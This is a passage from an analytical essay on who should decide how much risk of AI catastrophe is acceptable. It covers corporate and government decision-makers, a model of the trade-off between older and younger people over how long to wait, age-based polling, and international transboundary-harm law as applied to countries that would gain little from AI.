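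Financial stakes are a simpler explanation than personality. In the earlier case where C owns an AI company, C would accept a risk of up to 77% instead of 30%, without being any less cautious. But this explanation holds only if more money still adds much to a rich person's life. With γ at 2, someone who already consumes 1,000 times the level at which life is no better than death would accept at most a 0.1% risk for any amount of money. To accept more, they would have to be motivated by something else, such as fame, power or a place in history.

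Research on business leaders gives the selection claim some support. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013), in *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions*, gave American chief executives psychometric tests and found them more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than the general public. The evidence on founders is less clear. Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2016), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship*, compared entrepreneurs, managers and employees in an experiment with real money. The entrepreneurs considered themselves bolder, but their choices differed only in showing less aversion to losses. These studies concern careers and money, so they are weak evidence of how such people would treat risks to everyone's life.

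Selection could also happen without any difference in personality, because people who think a project is too dangerous tend not to work on it. If all five people in the example believed the risk was 40%, C, D and E would stay away and only A and B would be building, so a vote among the builders would be unanimous. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem with their own proposal, a vote among those able to launch, and consider including everyone the decision affects.

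Defenders of the company heads can argue that the heads know more than their critics because they see unreleased models and safety test results. That may make the heads' risk estimates better, but those estimates are higher than the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey, so it doesn't explain why they go ahead. Many of their employees see the same evidence, and more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Knowing the risk also doesn't settle how much of it E should have to bear.

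The evidence fits a weaker claim than Growiec and Prettner's. The people in charge probably accept more risk than the average person would, but pressure from rivals and the gains they expect may explain this as much as their characters do. Replacing a reckless chief executive with a cautious one would help if character were the problem, but the new one would face the same competitors.

### Who decides in late 2026

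At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The company's leadership, overseen by a board committee, then decides what to do, according to Alex Goryachev's account of the company's rules. The computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and the OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who has evaluated advanced models for the US government, will join it. In Fortune (2025), Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, especially if it could hire staff and play a robust role.

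OpenAI has used its power to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports on its pause in August, which former board member Helen Toner called a positive sign. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have followed without the pause. Researchers have some influence over a chief executive who needs them, but their departures may also leave fewer cautious people inside the company.

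OpenAI's pause did not bind anyone else. When several companies can each go ahead, the most willing one sets the level of risk, however careful the others are.

Some rules now apply to all the leading American companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed an AI safety accord. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding.

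Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same by the end of the year, but there are no penalties for missing the deadline. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January. These commitments cover how companies check their models but don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

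Congress is considering stronger measures, though none is law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer, describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

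A regulator with this power would have to agree before any company could launch, so the lower of the company's and the regulator's limits would apply. If the boldest company had A's limit and the regulator had C's, the limit would fall from 80% to 30%. But the regulator's limit would bind only companies in its own country. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when everyone follows national law, the curse reappears between nations, because the country that judges the project most favourably lets it go ahead.

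Most experts want neither companies nor governments to decide alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts who should set the thresholds at which AI developers must take extra precautions. They rated statements on this question from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set the thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
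| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The first of these had the lowest rating of all 98 statements in the survey. The experts also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). About a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector.

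They were less keen on input from the public (0.66) than from academics (1.43) or AI companies (1.12), and some argued that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. This lack of knowledge is a good reason to let experts estimate the risk, but a much weaker reason to let them choose how much risk is acceptable, since someone who knows nothing about neural networks can still know whether they would risk their life for 20 extra years.

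Existing standards would allow little of the risk that company heads mention. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the survey of 272 experts, says that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. It counts any disaster that kills more than a million people as a catastrophe, so the limit for extinction would presumably be much lower. But the experts consulted by Schuett and colleagues were evenly split on whether a company should be forbidden to deploy a system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably.

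Even a panel that represents everyone would need a decision rule. If its members were A, B, C, D and E, it would allow a 30% risk by majority vote and 3.8% by consensus.

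## Older and younger people and the pace of AI

The limits in the five-person example apply to a choice between AI now and AI never. If safety research keeps lowering the risk, people can also wait, and how long a person can reasonably wait depends heavily on their age.

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe at launch, R, falls at a rate of k a year, and that a person dies of other causes at a rate of m a year. If the risk today is R0 and the launch comes after t years, the person's chance of living to see it succeed is

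e^(−mt) × (1 − R0 × e^(−kt))

Another year of safety work raises the chance of success by about k × R. But the person may die during that year and miss a launch that would have worked, which costs them about m × (1 − R). Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, so the person wants to launch when

R = m/(m + k)

Suppose the risk is 50% today and k is 10%. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 6% chance of dying within a year, so would want to wait about three years, until the risk has fallen to 37.5%. A 60-year-old, with about a 1% chance, would wait 17 years, until the risk is 9%. A young adult, with a 0.1% chance, would wait about 39 years, until the risk is 1%. People in their late eighties, whose yearly chance of dying is above 10%, would launch today.

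Bostrom traces a similar rule to a 2021 model by Binder, in which the danger of waiting comes from other threats to humanity. In Bostrom's own calculations, the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Under the rule, that person would launch AI in about nine years, at a 20% risk of catastrophe.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | 80-year-old's chance of seeing success | Young adult's chance |
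|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 37.5% | 53% | 62% |
| In 9 years | 20% | 46% | 79% |
| In 39 years | 1% | 9% | 95% |

Waiting nine years instead of three does the 80-year-old fairly little harm and helps the young adult a lot. Waiting 39 years takes away most of the 80-year-old's chance.

Faster safety research would bring the two people's preferred waiting times closer together. If k were 50%, the 80-year-old would still wait about three years, but the young adult would wait only 11. If k were 2%, the 80-year-old would launch at once and the young adult would wait 118 years.

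Bostrom expects k to change over time. Safety work might go very quickly for some months once developers have a finished system to study, and then slow down. In his models, a short pause after the system is finished is therefore often best, and it would suit people of most ages. If safety progress then slowed to 1% a year, even the young adult would launch at any risk below 9%, because waiting longer would reduce the risk so little.

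### What the model leaves out

The model keeps each person's yearly chance of dying constant, but in reality it doubles roughly every eight years of adult life. Allowing for this shortens the young adult's preferred wait before launch from 39 years to 21, because by then they would be middle-aged. The risk of catastrophe at that launch would be 6%. The 80-year-old's wait drops from three years to two, so this correction alone nearly halves the gap between them.

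The model also ignores the ordinary years that people live before the launch, which are a reason to wait. If a success would give a person V more years of life, the rule becomes

R = (m − 1/V)/(m + k)

With V at 1,400, this hardly affects the 80-year-old. But if success would give them only 40 more years, they would wait eight years instead of three, until the risk was 22%.

An old person may live to see the launch but die before the treatments arrive. In the simplest version of the model, a fixed delay doesn't change the best launch date, because it lowers the chance of benefiting by the same proportion whenever the launch happens. The delay matters once the model also counts ordinary years of life. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, 45% of 80-year-olds would die during the delay, even if their death rate did not rise with age. The 80-year-old who hoped for 40 more years would then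 wait 11 years to launch instead of eight.

The conflict is therefore sharpest if AI would bring very long lives very soon. If it would bring only a few more decades of life, and bring them slowly, an 80-year-old has much less reason to hurry.

### Grandchildren and people not yet born

People who care about their families have reason to compromise, and Bostrom thinks that care for the young and care for the old might roughly cancel out. Friendship doesn't clearly favour either side, because the very old have lost many friends and the very young haven't made many yet.

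Suppose that the 80-year-old and the young adult in the waiting model are related, and each gives the other's chance half the weight of their own. The 80-year-old now wants to wait six and a half years instead of three, and the young adult 17 instead of 39. Bostrom is about right in terms of risk, since the 80-year-old's preferred risk falls by 11 percentage points and the young adult's rises by 8. But the young adult's preferred wait changes by 22 years, and the 80-year-old's by less than four.

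Haggstrom objects that the exchange works only between people who are already alive. Bostrom's calculation gives no credit for caring about future generations. This is a serious omission because it favors launching sooner. People who will be born in a century can't die of old age while they wait for the launch, so m is zero for them, and under the rule the launch should wait until no risk is left. They also can't care about today's pensioners in return. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best for humanity if they make extinction less likely. His new paper leaves future people for later research, and Haggstrom thinks he should answer for that choice of priorities.

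Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model assumes. Asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, most people, Haggstrom suspects, would think the question mad. Pushing ahead because they have misunderstood their own interests would be paternalism. Haggstrom doesn't reject all paternalism, but does reject a kind that could give people a 95% chance of death, a risk at which some of Bostrom's cases still recommend launching immediately. (In the waiting model, this happens when safety research is almost useless. If k is 0.1%, the average person would launch at any risk up to 96%.)

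Bostrom concedes that what people say they want may differ from what would be best for them, because they may hold different beliefs about the risk, care about future generations, misjudge their interests or give the answer that sounds respectable. Only misjudging their interests or trying to sound respectable would justify giving their answers less weight. The Australians who refused a 1% risk for 20 more years suggest that Haggstrom is right about many people, whatever their reasons.

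Haggstrom's last complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. But in the example above, even the selfish version of the model gives little support for rushing, since a person of Haggstrom's age, 58, would wait about 17 years.

### What people of different ages say

If people followed the waiting model, the old would want AI to go faster than the young do. Polls give little support for this.

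Young people have worried more about extinction. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Part of the gap was probably general gloom, since the young also worried more about asteroids and alien invasions. (They did not worry more about nuclear weapons.)

In Australia, the gap between younger and older people is smaller and less consistent. Roy Morgan found in October 2025 that 32% of people aged 25 to 34 saw a risk of extinction from AI within 20 years, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over. But among people aged 18 to 24, the figure was only 22%.

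Polls differ on which age group is more worried about the speed of AI. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). People under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or older, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reported the opposite in May. A February survey found almost no difference between age groups (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*).

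*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) surveys how Americans feel about the growing use of AI in daily life, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) surveys their views on regulation.

| Survey | Answer | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 61–65% | 61–65% |
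| YouGov, May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 64% | 79% |
| McClain and Park, June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | 55% | 59% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 74% | 70% |

In the seven-country experiment, support for regulating AI rose with age. The Annenberg figures were lowest for the two middle age groups (64% and 67%), but each group had only 200 to 500 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Of these surveys, only the AP-NORC poll found older people less worried than younger people about the speed of AI.

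The Future of Life Institute's survey comes closest to the question in the model, because it was about superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or be developed only after it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. This group was older than the general population. The 16% who were happy for development to continue under current conditions were younger, and nearly four in ten were under 35.

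### Why the polls don't fit the model

Different beliefs about the danger can't explain why older people are more cautious about AI, because those beliefs should make them less cautious. Older people worry less about extinction than younger people do, at least in the 2023 poll. They are also more hopeful about medicine: in the Annenberg survey from early 2026, 63% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 43% of those under 30.

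But hoping for better medicine is different from expecting to live for centuries. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 17% of people aged 65 and over think AI will be good for them personally over the next 20 years, while 28% expect it to be bad for them and 29% aren't sure. An 80-year-old who expects to die before AI cures diseases has nothing to gain from an early launch. This seems the most likely reason older people aren't impatient. If so, their views could change quickly if an AI-designed treatment made some old people young again.

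Familiarity with AI is a weaker explanation. About two thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. In 2023, frequent users of AI were more worried about extinction than people who never used it (63% against 37%), which might have explained some of the worry among the young. But in the summer of 2026, only 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, against 54% of non-users. The under-30s are among the heaviest users but are the most likely to expect AI to harm society, so something else must explain their views.

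How much people know about AI is different from how much they use it. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do, and nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or over. Among high scorers, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Knowledge of AI may explain part of older people's caution, but it doesn't explain why they worried less about extinction in 2023.

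Worry about jobs gives young people a reason to want AI delayed, apart from the risk of catastrophe. In YouGov's May poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on. McClain and Park found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. Job worries explain why young people have grown more cautious, but not why older people have too, since most people over 65 have no job to lose.

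Concern for grandchildren could explain why older people are cautious, but none of these surveys compares older people who have grandchildren with those who don't. Older people also tend to take fewer risks in general. Some apparent differences between ages may really be differences between parties, since young Americans lean left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while concern among conservatives has hardly changed.

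Young adults' opinion of AI has changed quickly, which also counts against the waiting model as an explanation of opinion. In 2021, only 31% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, and their chance of dying has hardly changed since then. The Australian survey that offered 20 more years of life for a 1% risk could provide a much better test if the researchers compared the answers by age.

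### Who has the votes

If people came to vote according to the waiting model, the median voter would set the date under majority rule, because each person's chance of seeing a success rises until their preferred date and falls afterwards. About half of voters in American presidential elections are over 50, so the median voter is about 50. A 50-year-old, with roughly a 0.5% chance of dying each year, would wait 24 years in the example. The vote would therefore set a much later date than an 80-year-old would want, even though older people turn out in much greater numbers than the young.

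Children have more years at stake than anyone else but cannot vote. Half of Americans are under 40, so if everyone could vote, including infants, the median voter would be about ten years younger and would wait about 32 years. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents vote on behalf of their children. This would help only if parents voted for their children's interests rather than their own, but most parents probably would when their children's lives were at risk.

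For now, leaders probably matter more than voters, and age seems to be a poor guide to what leaders will do about AI. President Trump, who turned 80 in June 2026, opposes slowing AI down, as the model would predict, but he gives competition with China as the reason. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are in their early forties. If they cared only about living to see AI succeed, they should want to wait about 30 years, but they are building it as fast as anyone.

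### Climate change and Covid-19

Governments already make decisions that help one age group at the expense of another. In climate policy, people pay now to cut emissions, and the young and the unborn receive most of the benefit. Slowing AI for safety would also favour the young. In YouGov's 2023 poll, age groups differed about as much in their concern about climate change as in their concern about AI.

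Cutting emissions mainly costs older people money, which later generations can repay. The philosopher John Broome has argued that people today could cut emissions without any sacrifice by leaving less capital to their descendants, who would still be better off with a stable climate. Slowing AI, however, might deprive an old person of decades of life, and nobody can compensate them after they die.

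During the Covid-19 pandemic, restrictions favoured the old. In 2020, an infected 85-year-old had roughly a 15% chance of dying and a 25-year-old about 0.01%, but the young lost schooling, work and social contact. Many accepted this to protect their parents and grandparents, which supports Bostrom's view that the young and old care about each other. With AI, the young would instead be asking the old to make a sacrifice.

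The old could reasonably call that a fair return, but the cases differ in two ways. First, governments could treat people differently by age during the pandemic, for example by vaccinating the old first, whereas an AI catastrophe would strike all ages at once. Second, a young person who stayed at home in 2020 can expect similar protection in old age. Philosophers such as Norman Daniels have argued that treating age groups differently can be fair because everyone who lives long enough passes through each age. That argument doesn't work for a decision that humanity makes only once, because neither an 80-year-old who dies while waiting nor a young adult who dies because the launch came too early will get another turn.

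### Could one age group repay the other?

The old would find it very hard to compensate the young for an early launch. In the example, launching in three years instead of 39 lowers the young adult's chance of seeing a successful launch from 95% to 62%. To make up for that, their life after a successful early launch would have to be about 53% better than after a successful later one. Gifts from the old could hardly improve their lives that much if AI had already made everyone rich, and compensation would be impossible if AI had killed everyone.

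The young are in a better position to compensate the old for waiting, because the compensation can start now. Better pensions and care would help, though they are a poor substitute for decades of life. Medical research that doesn't depend on superintelligence would be better compensation, because it reduces what the old lose by waiting. Cutting the 80-year-old's yearly chance of dying from 6% to 3% would lengthen their preferred wait from three years to eight, and lower the risk they want to accept from 37.5% to 23%.

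In a more extreme case, Bostrom supposes we became confident that ordinary medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, when it would be much safer. Those 50 years would carry a smaller risk of death than ten years do now, so most people alive today, including many who are already old, could expect to see the launch.

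## Risk imposed on countries that gain little

Old and young people who disagree about AI can at least vote in the same elections, but E, in the five-person example, lives abroad and has no vote in the country that builds the AI. Suppose that a leading country has 10% of the world's population, and that success would raise the value of its people's lives from 50 to 80 and the value of everyone else's, like E's, from 50 to 52.

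| Who decides | Highest risk allowed |
|---|---|
| The leading country alone | 37.5% |
| A planner who adds up everyone's expected welfare | 8.8% |
| The other countries, or a majority of humanity | 3.8% |

The leading country has some reason to be careful, since its own people would die in a catastrophe too. But it counts all of its gain and only its own deaths, which are a tenth of the total. At a risk of 20%, going ahead raises the expected value of each life in the leading country by 14 units and lowers that of each life elsewhere by 8.4. Nine people live elsewhere for every one in the leading country, so people elsewhere lose, in total, more than five times what the leading country gains.

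If the risk is low enough, the leading country could compensate the others for accepting it. At a 5% risk, each person elsewhere would need a life worth 52.6 after success instead of 52. Each citizen of the leading country would have to give nine of them a total of 5.7 units, and could give up 27.4 before losing out. At 20%, each person elsewhere would need 62.5, so each citizen of the leading country would have to give 94.5 units but could spare only 17.5. If welfare could be transferred between people without loss, compensation would work only up to a risk of 8.8%, which is exactly the planner's limit.

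The 10% is only a round number. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, which would put the planner's limit at 5.9%. Adding China would raise the share to about 21% and the limit to 13.6%. The other countries' limit would stay at 3.8% in both cases.

### How unevenly the gains may fall

The six companies that signed the White House accord are all American, and most of the computing power for advanced AI is in the United States, with China a distant second. Lundgren and Tallberg call these two countries the dominant AI powers.

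Economists expect the gains from AI to be spread across more countries than AI companies are. In *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) simulate how much AI will add to each region's output over ten years. They base their estimate of each region's productivity gain on how much of its work AI can affect, how well prepared its institutions and workers are, and whether it can get the necessary chips and data. Up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries.

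| Region | Extra output if AI raises productivity a lot | Extra output if it raises productivity a little |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in the rest of Asia, and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
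| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

These figures assume that every country has full access to the technology. In another simulation, export restrictions and similar barriers halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. The American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation in poorer countries narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

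An OECD paper, *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), gives similar reasons for expecting poorer countries to benefit less. These countries have fewer of the knowledge-intensive services where most of the gains occur, weaker digital infrastructure, less education and less access to finance. But the evidence is thin. The SUERF policy brief *Who benefits from generative AI* notes that most studies cover only the United States and a few other rich economies.

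In the IMF simulations, Americans gain about twice as much as people in low-income countries, whereas in the two-country model the leader gains 15 times as much as the others. The simulated gains are also far too small to justify the risks in the model. With logarithmic utility and Jones's value of life, which equates a year of life with six years of consumption, a 5.4% rise in consumption justifies a 0.9% risk for an American. A 2.7% rise justifies a 0.4% risk for someone in a poor country who values life at the same multiple of consumption. It justifies a 1.1% risk for someone living on $1,000 a year if the utility function that fits Americans also fits them, which is doubtful.

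So anyone who would accept a 10% or 20% risk must expect much more from AI than the IMF does, and these studies are a poor guide to who would receive such gains. If AI did most of the world's work, the profits might go mainly to the countries where its owners live and pay tax. People in some countries could even be worse off if AI succeeded, and those countries would have no reason to accept any risk. Cerutti and colleagues cite research finding that robots could reduce output in developing countries, especially by replacing unskilled labour.

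### The case that poor countries gain most

A poor country might instead gain far more than a rich one. Its people die younger, often from diseases that rarely kill anyone in rich countries, and an extra dollar benefits them more. By Bostrom's figures, 170,000 people die every day. About four in five of them live outside the rich countries. If AI made good medicine almost free, most of the people it saved would live in poorer countries.

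Suppose that people in a poor country have lives worth 30 units, and that success would raise this to 50. They would accept a risk of up to 40%, slightly more than the leader in the model. Now suppose that the leading country is already comfortable, and success would raise the value of its people's lives only from 60 to 70. It would refuse any risk above 14%. If the risk is 20% and the leader stops the project, each person in the poor country loses 10 units of expected value, and they have no vote on that decision either. Anyone who objects to rich countries risking foreigners' lives should also object if those countries ignore the effect on foreigners when they choose to wait.

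The weakest assumption in this argument is that the medicine would reach poor countries. Doctors have known for decades how to prevent or treat malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia, yet these still kill huge numbers of children there. Effective drug combinations for HIV became standard in rich countries in 1996 but took roughly another decade to reach large numbers of Africans, and millions died in the meantime.

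A ten-year wait of this kind would lower the poor country's limit only from 40% to 32%. This assumes that the 30 units are years of life and that the yearly chance of dying is constant, so about 28% of people would die before the medicine came. Even if the medicine might never come, people in the poor country would accept a 10% risk as long as they had more than a one-in-six chance of getting it. Doubts about access therefore don't refute the argument if the possible health gains are really this large.

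A better reply is that poor countries don't need superintelligence to gain many of these years of life. Rich countries that want to wait could pay for vaccines, mosquito nets and clinics now, which would save lives without endangering anyone. However, they could already have done this and mostly have not.

Failing to help people is also morally different from putting them in danger. Most people think a country mustn't poison foreigners but needn't invent medicines for them. This difference supports a country's decision to stop its own AI project. It gives weaker support to a worldwide ban, which would also prevent poor countries from building AI for themselves.

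The argument does give a reason not to treat "poor countries" and "countries that gain little" as the same group. E's country could be fairly rich, with good hospitals and no AI industry. If the leader thinks poor countries would gain most, it could ask them whether they want to take the risk.

### Smoke across a border

The best-known source of the rule in international law against harming other countries is a dispute between Canada and the United States over smoke. In the 1920s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, began to damage crops and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1935 the two countries agreed to let a tribunal settle the matter. The tribunal awarded $78,000 in damages, and in 1941 it set rules for the smelter's future emissions. It held that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury from fumes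 in another country.

Lawyers have since applied the principle to harms other than fumes. Miller (2023), in *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm*, uses it to ask what responsibility China might bear for Covid-19. If a government can be responsible for failing to control a virus, it might also be responsible for failing to control an AI company.

But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury. American lawyers also claimed for "invisible" damage, such as stunted growth, and lost that claim. A risk of extinction would be even harder to prove, because the injury would not occur until the catastrophe itself. The tribunal also had power over Canada only because Canada had agreed to it. A country that feared American AI would need the United States to agree to a similar tribunal.

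### A low probability of disaster

*Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, deals with danger before harm occurs. Its 19 articles cover legal activities that could cause significant harm abroad, and expressly include those with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The test combines the probability and the size of the harm, so a 1% chance of killing everyone should easily qualify. The people in charge are not excused for underestimating the danger if a properly informed observer would have seen it.

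The country where the activity takes place, which the commission calls the state of origin, would have to do several things:

- assess the possible harm to other countries before it authorises the activity
- notify the countries at risk and normally give them up to six months to respond
- consult them, if they ask, about how to prevent the harm
- take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk.

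AI puts every country at risk. A government that had not been told about an AI activity in another country could demand an explanation if it had reasonable grounds for concern. During the talks that followed, it could ask that country to suspend the activity for a reasonable time, where appropriate.

The consultations should aim for an "equitable balance of interests". Governments are supposed to weigh the activity's benefits to the state of origin against the potential harm to other states, and consider whether safer alternatives exist. In the two-country model, the leader's gain at a 5% risk is about five times the others' loss, so the balance might favour going ahead. At a 20% risk, the gain is less than a fifth of the loss, so it would not. But the commission doesn't assign weights to these factors, and each government would weigh them itself.

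If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, because the commission deliberately gave the other countries no veto. The state's duty to prevent harm requires only due diligence, meaning that it must make its best efforts. A government that tested its AI thoroughly, consulted everyone and still faced a 10% risk could argue that it had met its obligations.

It is also unclear whether the articles cover AI. They apply only to harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences", a condition the commission included to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy. The commission gives the example of a stockpile of weapons, where the risk of an accidental explosion counts but the risk that someone decides to use the weapons in a war does not. An AI system that escapes control and kills people resembles the accident, while a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus resembles the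 war. A government that wanted to avoid the articles could also argue that software has no significant physical properties, although data centres and the machines that AI controls do.

The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only took note of them, according to a United Nations commentary, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them as of 2015. Courts can still enforce the parts that reflect customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law.

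### Paying for damage

International law can also make a country pay for harm it caused without breaking any rule, according to *Transboundary harm*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. The strictest example is the 1972 convention on space objects, which makes a country that launches a satellite absolutely liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground, however careful the launch was. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

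A similar rule for AI would spare victims from having to prove negligence, which is difficult when nobody fully understands why a system did what it did. It would also give governments a reason to prevent accidents. But it would do nothing about extinction, which leaves no survivors to pay. The prospect of damages could even distort a government's priorities, since it would gain more from preventing a disaster that kills a million foreigners than from preventing one that kills everybody. (Its own people's deaths would still give it a reason to prevent both.)

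Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares AI with nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries, financial crises and environmental damage to see how liability could work across borders. In nuclear power, governments cover losses above a ceiling because a disaster could be too large for a private insurer. Tran questions whether taxpayers should do the same for AI companies, whose products may not serve the public as clearly as vaccines do. A catastrophic AI accident would also cause more damage than any single state could repair. Tran suggests that countries could pool the risk, but expects rivalry between the leading powers to obstruct this.

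### The climate opinion

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what countries must do about climate change. The court applied the duty to prevent harm to the whole climate system, rejecting some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage from one country to another, like the smoke from Trail. It held that due diligence includes assessing risks, notifying and consulting other states where appropriate, and taking precautions if necessary, and that more capable countries must do more.

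UNRIC's *Climate*, a UN summary, points out that the duty binds every country, including those outside the climate treaties. Countries also owe it to the international community as a whole, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. That could help countries without AI companies, because a state could complain without showing that it had suffered a special injury.

The opinion would be a useful precedent for AI, but applying it raises two problems. First, the duty concerns harm to the environment, and an AI catastrophe might leave forests and oceans intact. A lawyer could answer that the court has long understood the environment to include people's living space and health. The second problem is harder to solve. The court demanded a strict standard of care for the climate because the scientific evidence of danger, for which it relied on the UN's climate panel,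 is beyond dispute. AI researchers have no such agreement about the risk of catastrophe.

Attribution would be easier than for the climate. Every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a few have companies that could build superintelligence.

Enforcement is the main problem. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinions are not binding, and it can hear a case between two states only if both accept its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China does so in general. The UN Security Council could act on a judgment, but both countries have a veto there.

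### A human right not to face extinction

Some lawyers think governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, base this duty on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They combine this principle with the right to life, which requires a state to protect people from private companies as well as from its own officials. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, so the duty falls on the governments that could regulate them.

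This argument covers a small chance of total loss better than the others do, because the precautionary principle is meant for dangers of unknown probability. The principle's legal status is disputed. Druzin and colleagues call it a general principle of international law, but acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as one. Some scholars also think it applies only to the environment.

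Critics object that the principle forbids everything, since inaction has dangers too. Druzin and colleagues reply that its usual wording requires only cost-effective measures, and that even the law professor Cass Sunstein, a leading critic, accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a fair defence of regulation, but it doesn't settle how much risk to accept. The right to life could also support continuing to develop AI. Druzin and colleagues note that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, urges governments to use AI to protect that right by improving health. A patient who would die during a pause could appeal to the same right as E.

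Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because it has working courts, which people have already used to challenge governments over climate change. But those courts mostly help people against their own governments. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of older Swiss women who had sued Switzerland for doing too little about climate change. On the same day, it rejected a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against 32 other countries, because the six were not within those countries' jurisdiction. E could perhaps sue E's own government for failing to press the leading country, but probably could not sue the leading country.

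### What countries without frontier AI want

Countries without leading AI companies have used the UN to ask for a say in how AI is governed and a share of its benefits. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. Neither can stop an AI project or set a limit on risk. The panel could still matter in court if it gave judges an agreed account of the dangers of AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did for climate change.

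Most of the demands concern access. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a declaration proposing a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. That July, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China, called for the UN to lead AI governance and for developing countries to get access to the technology. These governments seem to worry more about missing the benefits than about extinction. Their position makes sense in the two-country model, because people who get a larger share of the gain have reason to accept a higher risk. If success took everyone else from 50 to 60 instead of 52, their limit would rise from 3.8% to 16.7%.

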